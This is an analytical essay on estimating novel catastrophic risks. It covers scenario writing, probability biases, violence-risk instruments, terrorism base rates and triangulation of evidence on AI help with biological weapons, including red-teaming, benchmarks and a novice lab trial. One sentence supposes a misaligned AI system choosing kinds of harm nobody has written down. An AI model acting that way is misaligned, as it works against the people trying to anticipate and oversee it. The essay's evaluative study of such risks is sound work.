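The method also depends heavily on which worst case officials consider reasonable. Britain's 2017 register had a reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza in which half the population caught the disease and as many as 750,000 people died. A separate entry for emerging infectious diseases allowed for up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had considered a catastrophe of roughly the right size, but they had assumed influenza would cause it. The public inquiry into Covid-19 later criticised the reliance on a single scenario.

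### Why the description has to come first

The main argument for scenarios is that a risk estimate covers only the events in its event space, so a catastrophe that nobody has described adds nothing to the estimate, however likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues build a mathematical model on this idea. In the model, events move from unimagined to imagined to observed and never back, because it assumes that nobody forgets anything. Every possible catastrophe would eventually happen if people simply waited, and scenario writers try to identify catastrophes before then.

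To put a price on catastrophes, the model uses a standard formula from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time *t*, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another. If the rate is λ per year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. A catastrophe that happens on average once in 50 years and costs $50 billion on average has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Actual yearly costs vary widely around that figure, because most years have no catastrophe. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues mention, the standard deviation of the yearly cost is $10 billion.

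An analyst who uses only historical data estimates λ as the number of events divided by the years of observation, which gives zero for anything that has not yet happened. Carpenter and colleagues' alternative, the "process-knowable risk estimator", adds an estimate of λ × ξ for every imagined event. The invented figures below show the difference.

| Type of event | Frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
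|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | once in 50 years | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Imagined, regional | once in 100 years | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Imagined, global | once in 1,000 years | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |

The analyst who uses only past events estimates losses of $1 billion a year, while the scenario-based estimate is $4 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who casually notices each imagined risk with probability π. The average shortfall is then (1 − π) × λ × ξ, summed over the imagined risks. With π at 25%, this analyst's estimate averages $1.75 billion, which is $2.25 billion too low. The analyst also underestimates how widely losses could vary.

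This is a theorem about a model, and nobody has tested it in the field. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analyst's error against their own estimator, so an analyst who leaves out some of its positive terms will always estimate too low. They allow for mistakes in the estimated losses but assume these average out to zero. People might instead consistently exaggerate the frequency of whatever they have just read about. If they double it for both imagined events in the table, the scenario-based estimate becomes $7 billion, which is $3 billion too high and as far from the truth as the estimate based on past events alone. With any larger exaggeration, the analyst who ignored the scenarios is more accurate.

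Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out other things. Attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. Attackers can read published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might choose kinds of harm that nobody has written down, so some scenarios may have to stay private. If other people would gradually have thought of the same risks anyway, speculation helps most in the early rounds.

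### Keeping the writers away from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another to estimate their probability and cost. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing is badly placed to judge it extremely unlikely. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, can read the same scenario sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero.

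How well scenario analysis works depends on the underwriters. In the favourable version of their model, Carpenter and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that underwriters correct their estimates more strongly for larger imagined calamities. They also consider anxious underwriters, whose inflated estimate for a single scenario pushes the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or prohibit a technology. An analyst who had never seen the scenario might have avoided that mistake.

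The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the US Congress created in 2002, divides scenario analysis between the government and insurers. Insurers had little data on terrorist attacks, so the government agreed to pay most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2017 the Treasury has also invented an attack each year and had nearly all insurers except the small ones estimate what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. It puts the terrorism insurance programme's cost at $4 million to $7 million a year and the response rate among the relevant insurers at 90% or more.

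In the scenario in the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet as it leaves Dulles airport and blow it up over Ashburn, Virginia, home to the world's largest concentration of data centres. At the same time, they release malware against a large cloud provider, whose service returns in four stages over a week. Insurers estimated that they would owe a total of about $14.6 billion, according to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Cyber losses account for almost 90% of that, and the aircraft explosion for most of the rest. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, came to only about $1.5 billion.

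That is a useful discovery that a list of threats would not have produced. But the Treasury asks insurers only for losses, and nobody in the exercise estimates how likely the attack is. The exercise therefore gives an estimate of ξ but not of λ, which is much harder to estimate for a novel threat. The Treasury also sets some of the loss assumptions itself. It tells insurers to assume total property damage within 100 metres of the explosion, 50% damage between 100 and 300 metres, and the deaths of 40% of the workers they cover in the impact zone. For the physical damage, the insurers mainly have to look up what they have insured there. Estimating the cyber losses takes more judgement, since they must consider which customers rely on the cloud provider and which have backups.

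In the 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI because it gives less weight to implausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise isn't evidence for this, because underwriters are never asked for a probability and so have no way to call a scenario implausible. The essay also cites official reviews that credit the programme with making the terrorism insurance market healthier, but the federal promise to share losses could alone explain that improvement.

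The essay also takes seriously the objection that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, whereas the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios stay in one place or last a week. Carpenter and colleagues reply that most of the damage would still be of kinds insurers already price, whatever role AI played in causing it. This is a fair point about a week without cloud services, but it is much less convincing for a disaster that insurers themselves might not survive.

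### What a vivid story does to a probability

Suppose one person estimates the chance of a terrorist attack, and another separately estimates the chance of an attack by Al Qaeda and the chance of an attack by anyone else. The second person's two estimates should add up to roughly the first person's estimate. Mandel and colleagues report that in two experiments with undergraduates in 2005, David Mandel found that they added up to 2.4 times as much on average. At that rate, a group that puts the risk of an attack at 10% would reach 24% by estimating two kinds of attack separately and adding the results, without learning anything new.

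This is the unpacking effect, which also made the tribe probabilities in the ACH experiment add up to far more than 100%. The usual explanation, support theory, is that people judge how likely something is by how much support for it comes to mind, and a specific description brings more to mind than a general one. The theory predicts no inflation when there are only two complementary options, such as "attack" and "no attack". Some studies, including one with intelligence analysts, have found totals below 100% in that case. The inflation grows as the list of scenarios gets longer, so a committee can raise its estimate of the risk just by writing more of them.

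Having different people write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities doesn't stop the estimates from adding up to too much. Mandel's students made this error even though they had not written any scenarios and had no story to defend. Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent it either. In the survey *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged how likely various diagnoses were, using a verbal scale, a numerical scale or both. Their answers added up to too much on every scale, and the excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. A risk committee that writes "possible" next to six scenarios may be making the same mistake, and it has no total to check.

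A ratio of 2.4 shows that the answers are inconsistent, but not which answer was wrong. Perhaps the single figure was too low because people had forgotten some of the ways an attack could happen. A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein also supports this explanation. They showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, and showed others a version with several major causes removed. The second group should have raised the probability of "all other problems" to about 47% to account for the missing causes, but they gave it 14%. The best experimental argument for writing scenarios is that people neglect what is missing from a list, though they also overweight what is on it.

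Detail within a single scenario causes a separate error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations during the following year. Some estimated the chance of a break for any reason, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break. Their average was 0.47%, even though a break for any reason includes a break after an invasion. The forecasters found the break easier to believe when the invasion gave a reason for it.

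A scenario comes true only if every step in it does. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33% chance, and at 50% per step the chance falls to 3%. Each added step makes the scenario less probable, even though the extra detail makes it more convincing. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* links this kind of error to fear of a real-world threat, reporting that people who did worse on probability problems tended to see terrorism as a greater risk. This is a correlation, and it may be that worried people reason less carefully about terrorism.

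These findings are a problem for *Dark Speculation*, which recommends "thick" narratives with plenty of causal detail. In its model, more detail makes estimates less noisy without raising them, but the experiments suggest that detail does raise them. One solution is to estimate the loss and the frequency separately. The Atlanta details help an insurer estimate the loss, but the probability of that exact bomb at that corner at 11 a.m. on that Tuesday is practically zero. A decision-maker needs the frequency of the whole class, perhaps radiological bombs in American cities. Underwriters could estimate that frequency before they see the story, then divide it among the scenarios so that their combined frequency can't exceed that of the class.

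### Experiments with experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had experts on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios of how those countries might develop. Their probabilities for the various futures then added up to well over 100%. The book is best known for finding that open-minded "foxes", who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. In the scenario exercises, however, the foxes inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs did. Their willingness to take many possibilities seriously, which normally helps them predict, led them to find each scenario a little too plausible.

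An organisation that wants imaginative scenarios will naturally recruit assessors like Tetlock's foxes, who seem to most need a check on what their probabilities add up to.

A more direct comparison comes from the forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community. The organisers gave some forecasters scenario training, which taught them to think up new futures, use decision trees, and avoid incoherent scenarios and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Others received probability training, which taught them to use reference classes and average several estimates, and they were more accurate than the scenario group. However, the questions were mostly about events within the next year or so, and the possible answers were supplied. The tournament was therefore a weak test of whether scenario training helps people think of something that nobody has asked about.

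Controlled studies of scenario planning in organisations have generally measured outcomes other than accuracy. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found that experts changed their views of an investment after seeing how it would fare in a particular scenario, and came to prefer more flexible options. A planner might reasonably want flexibility in an uncertain future even if scenario planning didn't make probability estimates more accurate. But the study can't show whether the scenarios resembled what later happened.

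### Attaching forecast questions to a scenario

J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a fix in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Scenario planners would still describe several distant futures, but for each one they would also write a cluster of short-term questions with clear answers that should differ depending on which future is approaching. Skilled forecasters would give probabilities for those questions and update them, and the planners would use these forecasts to judge which scenario deserves more attention.

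An invented example shows how scenarios and numerical estimates fit together. Suppose planners give a 10% chance to a future in which AI makes chemical terrorism much easier. They ask whether police in any country will charge someone in the coming year with using an AI model to plan a chemical attack. They think this has a 60% chance if that future is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a charge would raise the 10% estimate to 25%, and a year without one would lower it to about 5%.

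The planners can learn from the forecasters' answer before the year is over. The planners' own figures imply a 24% chance of a charge (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). If good forecasters say 40%, at least one of those figures is wrong. If the planners keep the 60% and the 20%, they have to raise the chance of the dangerous future from 10% to 50%. But if they keep the 60% and decide that a charge has a 30% chance even in the safer future, the same forecast implies only a 33% chance of the dangerous one. The result depends heavily on these two conditional probabilities, which the planners estimate by judging how the story connects to the question.

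Tournaments have shown that trained forecasters can do well on short-term questions of this kind, but not that a cluster of such questions reveals which distant future is coming. Testing that would take years of outcomes. The wet-lab trial illustrated the problem, since its clear result about AI and novices changed the median estimate of epidemic risk only slightly. For a government or a developer, a benefit that is easier to obtain may come earlier, while the scenarios are being written. Writers who have to name something observable within a year, and say how its probability differs between their scenarios, will soon discover which scenarios yield no predictions.

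## Structured professional judgement against scored instruments

Finding out whether a set of scenarios anticipated what happened can take decades. Psychologists and psychiatrists who assess violent offenders can check their assessments within a few years, using police and hospital records of who was violent again. They use at least 400 instruments worldwide, according to Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores*. Researchers have repeatedly tested structured judgement and numerical scoring on the same people.

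### Two ways to finish a checklist

*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* compares the makers of actuarial instruments to insurers. The makers follow a large group of offenders, find which recorded facts go with later violence, and give each fact a fixed number of points. They then publish a table that converts each total into a probability of violence over a set period. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is a well-known actuarial instrument. If an instrument's table gives 40% for a total of 14, an assessor who counts 14 points reports 40%, regardless of what else she knows about the offender.

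In structured professional judgement, the assessor also rates a fixed list of risk factors that research has linked to violence. The HCR-20, for example, has 20, covering the person's history, present mental state and future circumstances. She then considers how much each factor matters in this case and writes a formulation, an account of why this person might become violent and what could set it off. The manual calls this telling "a story about an individual". Finally, she rates the risk as low, moderate or high, but she doesn't have to base this rating on a total score. For instance, a man with few risk factors may have bought a gun and told his brother that he will shoot his former wife. Any sensible assessor would rate him high despite his low total.

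Both methods start from a fixed list, so comparing them mostly tests the last step, where the assessor either adds up points or makes a judgement. The intelligence analysts using ACH went wrong at that step.

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who offended had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate the two groups.

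### The direct comparisons

Guy (2008) gathered 113 studies in *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*. In 44 samples, with 8,634 people, researchers had used both a structured judgement tool and an actuarial instrument, and the average AUC was about 0.67 for each. But they had added up the items on the structured tool and ignored the assessor's rating, so they were comparing two scores. Only 10 samples, with 1,031 people, tested the assessor's rating against an actuarial instrument. The assessor's rating had an AUC of 0.65 and the actuarial instruments 0.63, with margins of error of about 0.07 either way, so these studies could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method.

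In the 44 comparisons, a plain sum of the items predicted violence and other antisocial behaviour as well as instruments with their own statistical scoring rules did. This suggests that choosing the right items matters more than weighting them precisely.

Chevalier tested the value of judgement on a much larger scale, comparing judged ratings with item totals from the same tools in 69 samples totalling 10,871 people. The average AUC was 0.701 for the ratings and 0.698 for the totals. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, and the ratings did better in five of them. About four such differences would be expected by chance.

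The judged rating can still add something to the total if the two are wrong about different people. In the 23 samples where Chevalier could check this, each step up in the judged rating nearly doubled the odds of the outcome among people with the same total (an odds ratio of 1.96). If 20% of those rated low went on to offend, that ratio implies about 33% of those rated moderate and 49% of those rated high would too. Chevalier had worried beforehand that researchers might run this analysis mainly when it favours the rating, so the true benefit may be smaller. The result is still a good reason to record both the total and the rating.

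Some evidence favours scoring. Chevalier cites a 2009 meta-analysis on sexual offending in which offenders and non-offenders differed by 0.67 standard deviations on actuarial instruments and 0.66 on the total scores of a structured tool, but by only 0.46 on the ratings that assessors made by judgement using the same tool. Ryland (2025) reviewed 28 tools that police officers use and found that the actuarial ones did better. Assessors also tend to reduce accuracy when they override the result of an actuarial instrument. Judgement seems to do best when it is part of the method from the start, and even then it is about as accurate as the score.

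The comparison with unaided opinion is less close. Viljoen and Goossens (2025) pooled 31 studies (45,673 judgements) that tested risk tools directly against unstructured judgement. Total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after allowing for weaknesses in the studies. This test was needed because an earlier review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had found serious flaws in 89% of the studies behind the accepted view. Many had used legal decisions as a substitute for clinicians' opinions. However, the new result is again about total scores. Guy's averages were 0.69 for judged ratings and 0.58 for unaided opinion, but the second figure came from only six samples.

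### How good is "as good as"?

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples totalling nearly 25,000 people from 13 countries. They found no sign that accuracy depended on whether a tool was actuarial or used structured professional judgement, though this does not mean that either was very accurate. Of the people whom the violence prediction tools rated moderate or high risk, 41% went on to offend violently, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

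In the typical sample, 68% of people did not offend violently, so the 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Of every 100 people, about 32 offended violently, and assessors had rated 29 of them moderate or high risk. Assessors had also given those ratings to about 44 of the 68 who did not. The rate of violence was therefore only about 41% among people rated moderate or high, compared with 32% overall and 9% among those rated low. Fazel and colleagues conclude that the tools are better for screening out people at low risk than for deciding whom to detain.

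Results also depend on where the assessment takes place. In Chevalier's analysis, judged ratings averaged an AUC of 0.79 in Dutch samples and 0.58 in American ones, and the totals showed nearly the same gap. Both did worse in everyday practice than in research projects. These gaps are far larger than any between judging and scoring.

The people who design an instrument often test it too, and they may earn money from its manuals and training. Singh, Grann and Fazel found in 2013 that reported predictive validity was about twice as high in designers' studies as in independent ones, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. Guy had found no such effect, but two of her supervisors, Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart,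 had helped write the HCR-20.

Calibration is a bigger gap. The main attraction of an actuarial instrument over a verdict of "moderate" is that it supplies a probability, but researchers have seldom checked whether that probability is right. A probability table based on one group of patients can overstate the risk in a less violent group, even if the AUC is just as good there. Reporting calibration "is rare in this field", according to *Prediction of reoffending risk in men convicted of sexual offences*, which presents a set of newer tools along with their calibration. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* found wide margins of error around the estimates from two popular instruments.

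Supporters of structured judgement also make an untested claim, that it helps assessors prevent violence. Guy argues that if accuracy is equal, assessors should prefer the method that helps with prevention, since many actuarial instruments rely on facts about the past that no treatment can change. Neuroscience News' *Psychiatric Assessments for Predicting Violence are Ineffective* describes a study that followed 409 patients after their discharge from secure units in England and Wales. The items of the latest HCR-20 predicted violence poorly, eight of them no better than chance, and the researchers say there is no current evidence that structured judgement prevents violence. Poor prediction could in principle mean that prevention worked, if staff treated the people they had rated as dangerous. Fazel and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing studies that followed people forward with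 studies based on old records, and found no difference. They call for clinical trials to resolve the question.

### Tools for terrorism

Specialists in violent extremism mostly chose structured professional judgement, largely because they lacked the data for anything else. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes three difficulties. Researchers had looked for what terrorists have in common, often without checking whether people who never attack anyone have it too. Few convicted extremists reoffend. Radicalisation can lead to extreme opinions, group membership or violence, and the same factors may not predict all three.

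The review covers 20 studies of six tools, five of which use structured judgement. The researchers never assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent, so they always knew, or could have known, how each case had ended. Several papers published after the review's cut-off date at the end of 2021 don't report such a study either.

The best-studied tool is the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), which lists ten longer-term characteristics and eight warning behaviours that tend to appear closer to an attack. Across four studies, its total score correlated at 0.62 with whether a person had committed extremist violence. The equivalent figures for the HCR-20 and the VRAG are about 0.40 and 0.48, and Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues are rightly suspicious that a newer tool for a rarer crime appears to beat both. The four results range from 0.21 to 0.82, and the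 highest comes from a sample of 44 homeless people, only two of whom had been violent. Most studies of the TRAP-18 relied on news reports and other public sources, but one team that tried this found that data for 11 of the 18 items were missing more often than not. The tool is also a commercial product, and its lead developer co-wrote most of the studies.

Many governments and security agencies use the VERA-2R, the current version of the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment. The review included only one study of the original VERA's performance, which applied it to five famous cases using information from Google. Two later studies of the VERA-2R were also retrospective, and nobody has published evidence that its ratings predict violence.

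None of the 20 studies tested ratings of low, moderate or high risk that assessors reached by judgement. They tested item counts, even though nearly all the tools tell assessors not to rely on a count. Assessors may also agree less in practice than in research. For the ERG22+, which the English prison service developed, two experienced researchers agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. The reviewers conclude that the tools are useful checklists, but the evidence is too weak to recommend one over another.

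### One attacker in ten thousand

Even an excellent tool for predicting terrorism would flag mostly people who would never attack anyone, because the base rate is so low. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will carry out an attack, and that police have a tool that flags 80% of attackers and clears 90% of everyone else. In a population of a million, there are 100 attackers. The police would flag 80 of them along with 99,990 other people, or about 1,250 for every attacker flagged.

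Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The tool flags 80% of attackers and 10% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by eight, from 1:9,999 to 8:9,999, which is a probability of 0.08%. The table applies the same imaginary tool to groups with different base rates. The 3% base rate is roughly the rate at which convicted violent extremists reoffend, according to Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues.

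| Group | Base rate | Chance that a flagged person is a true case | People flagged per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sample in studies of violent offending | 32% | 79% | 1.3 |
| Convicted violent extremists | 3% | 20% | 5 |
| General population | 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 |

Real tools are much less accurate than this imaginary one. At the accuracy Fazel and colleagues found for violence tools, police would flag about 7,000 people for each attacker if assessors flagged everyone rated moderate or high. Police would also learn little from clearing someone, because 99.99% of unassessed people are harmless, and even the imaginary tool would raise that only to 99.998% among those it cleared.

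Replacing the score with a judgement doesn't help, because an assessor who rates someone "high" faces the same base rate. Starting with a smaller group, such as people whose relatives have reported a threat, does help, since far more than one in 10,000 of them may be dangerous. How burdensome the response is also matters. Detaining 1,250 people to stop one attacker is indefensible, but a company looking for would-be attackers among an AI model's users might find it worthwhile to check 1,250 accounts briefly.

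### Where the list comes from

The violence studies give some support to structured judgement about novel threats. Assessors who worked through a good list and then used their judgement did about as well as a formula, so an organisation that can't build a formula doesn't necessarily lose much accuracy. Nobody can calculate item weights for a harm that has never happened, but unweighted item totals did well in those studies.

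The list of risk factors is much harder to replace. Psychologists chose the items on both kinds of instrument by studying thousands of people who did or didn't become violent. Someone listing the warning signs of an AI-assisted attack has no comparable cases to study, and a form with 20 boxes can make guesses look like findings. The direct comparisons can't show how well structured judgement works with an untested list, because the instruments they compared used risk factors that earlier research had already identified.

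Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis in which psychological and personality factors familiar from general violence research explained more about extremism than age, sex and other social characteristics did. This contradicts the assumption of many terrorism researchers that the ordinary risk factors for violence would be of little use for extremists. People who face a new threat may therefore do better to borrow a tested list of risk factors from the nearest familiar harm and add to it than to write an entirely new one.

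## Triangulation across independent lines of evidence

Even with a good list of risk factors to borrow, an assessor has to decide how much to trust her findings, and every source of evidence about a novel threat has some obvious weakness. Triangulation means checking a conclusion against several lines of evidence whose likely errors differ. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, trace the name to surveying. Since at least the 1600s, surveyors have used distances they could easily measure to calculate ones they couldn't.

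Scientists need independent lines of evidence because repeating a flawed study doesn't fix it. *Robust research needs many lines of evidence* (Munafò and Davey Smith, 2018) describes a common laboratory test in which a glowing protein shows how active a cell is. If the chemical under study also glows, every repetition gives the same wrong answer, however careful the researchers are. A test that doesn't depend on light would expose the mistake.

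### How to triangulate

The analyst starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to count for or against it, such as "A beginner with a mid-2025 AI model is at least twice as likely to complete the main laboratory steps of making a virus." The claim "AI increases biological risk" is too vague for this.

She then chooses her lines of evidence. *Evidence triangulation in health research* has a central rule, which is to identify the most important weakness of each approach and then look for evidence that doesn't share it. Before seeing any results, she writes down what each line should show if the claim is true or false, and which way its weakness would push the result. Lawlor and colleagues recommend approaches whose biases run in opposite directions. If a method that tends to exaggerate an effect and one that tends to understate it both find the effect, bias is a poor explanation for the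 agreement.

When the lines of evidence disagree, the analyst has to explain why before she draws a conclusion, preferably with an explanation she can check separately. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as something researchers plan in advance, rather than a review of existing studies. An AI developer with a release date usually has to rely on such a review.

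### Three findings, or one finding three times

Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 9, or 10%. Three findings then come in, and each is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies by three each time:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9, or odds of 3 to 1

The claim now has a 75% chance of being true. But if all three findings repeat one source, she learns something only from the first. The odds then rise only to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

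In general, the factor for a second finding is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, with both probabilities conditional on the first finding. Once the first finding has appeared, a pure copy of it will appear whether or not the claim is true, so the copy's factor is 1.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each source, working independently, would support the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, but each of the two later sources has a 50% chance of having copied the first. Each later finding then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and the final probability is 37%. The possibility of copying removes about three quarters of the increase in probability that the two later findings would have provided if they were known to be independent.

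### Curveball's travels

Circular reporting happens when a claim from one source reaches analysts by several routes, so that the copies seem to confirm one another. For example, when Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had stockpiles of biological weapons, he relied on the CIA. The CIA, according to the National Security Archive, relied principally on information it had obtained indirectly from Curveball, an informant who lied about the weapons. Powell's speech and the CIA's assessment were therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

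Tracing each report back to the original observer, and counting observers instead of reports, would prevent that error. It would help less with another problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the official inquiry found Curveball influenced assessments even in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge. Analysts who already believed his story may have let it shape how they read unrelated evidence, and a list of sources would not reveal that.

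### What a shared benchmark does

AI researchers can make the same mistake with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions for models. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists answering in their own specialities scored 22.1%.

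In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) then gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, including that same virology test. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that raw accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and 17% with AI, so even the group with AI got most answers wrong.

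The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. When a novice passes on a model's answer to a virology question, the novice's score partly repeats the model's score on the virology test. Experts in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues also raised their estimates of epidemic risk on the assumption that AI would match top virologists on this test. An analyst could list the model's score, the novices' scores and the experts' forecasts as three findings, but all of them depend on one set of questions.

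Benchmark scores in different fields appear to be highly correlated, as METR (2026) notes in an essay on laboratory trials, so adding more benchmarks provides less independent evidence. Different lines of evidence can also share researchers. Righetti, who built the six-parameter model of bioterrorism, also worked on the expert survey and was a senior author of the largest laboratory trial. If he is wrong about which step of an attack is hardest, the error could affect all three, though his involvement is no reason to doubt any of them.

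### Four lines of evidence on biological weapons

For the claim about beginners, the main lines of evidence have different blind spots.

| Line of evidence | What it misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Hands-on work, and the vague questions beginners ask | Overstates the help |
| Expert red-teaming | What beginners would do with the model's advice | Could go either way |
| Laboratory trials with novices | Later models and more practised users | Understates the help available now |
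| Incident records | Attempts that nobody detected or disclosed | Understates the threat |

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how much difference it would make. Anthropic used this evidence alongside benchmarks and two trials of written planning to assess Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. The experts' median rating was 2 out of 4, and none gave the top rating, according to an online summary of the *Claude Mythos Preview* system card. The model scored 57% on the virology test, compared with 22% for experts. Yet participants using it in the virology planning trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and none produced a complete protocol, according to the summary's section on evaluations.

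These results are compatible because a benchmark scores each question separately, while one bad step can ruin a protocol. The people using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had averaged 6.6 critical errors, so both the benchmark and the planning trial indicate that models are improving, although they suggest very different distances from a working weapon. Anthropic organised both, so they share any bias that comes from a developer testing its own product.

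Few incidents are on record. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons") reports that Anthropic acknowledged users had asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Such requests are evidence of interest, and perhaps of intent, but they don't show whether anyone could have acted on the answers. The absence of a known attack is also weak evidence.

### The trial with 153 novices

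*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose results forecasters had failed to predict. The trial was the largest test of whether AI help carries over to the laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only a short period. Here 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

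Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI appeared to help modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a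 typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The chance of a non-significant result was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% if AI made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 40% after learning only that the result was not significant. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. The AI group did slightly worse, which should lower both figures somewhat.

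The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had also been too optimistic about the internet group, expecting 12% of it to finish. But the ratio they expected, 2.25 (27% to 12%), lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore gave stronger evidence that the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty of the work than that AI was useless for it. Active Site ran the trial, and its *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* is suitably cautious, claiming only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

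### Experts and later models

No experts took part, and the result can't simply be extrapolated to them. A trained biologist can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, which many of the novices couldn't do, but she also has less to learn. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training to gain more than novices, and specialists to gain mostly speed and breadth. METR considers trials with expert teams essential for assessing some of the worst threats, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define.

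The models in the trial were soon out of date, as METR counts four new frontier models that appeared while the trial was running. METR proposes two such trials a year to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker benchmarks correctly. This trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a major biology benchmark. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models judged that they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The trial doesn't contradict that judgment, because it tested models from mid-2025.

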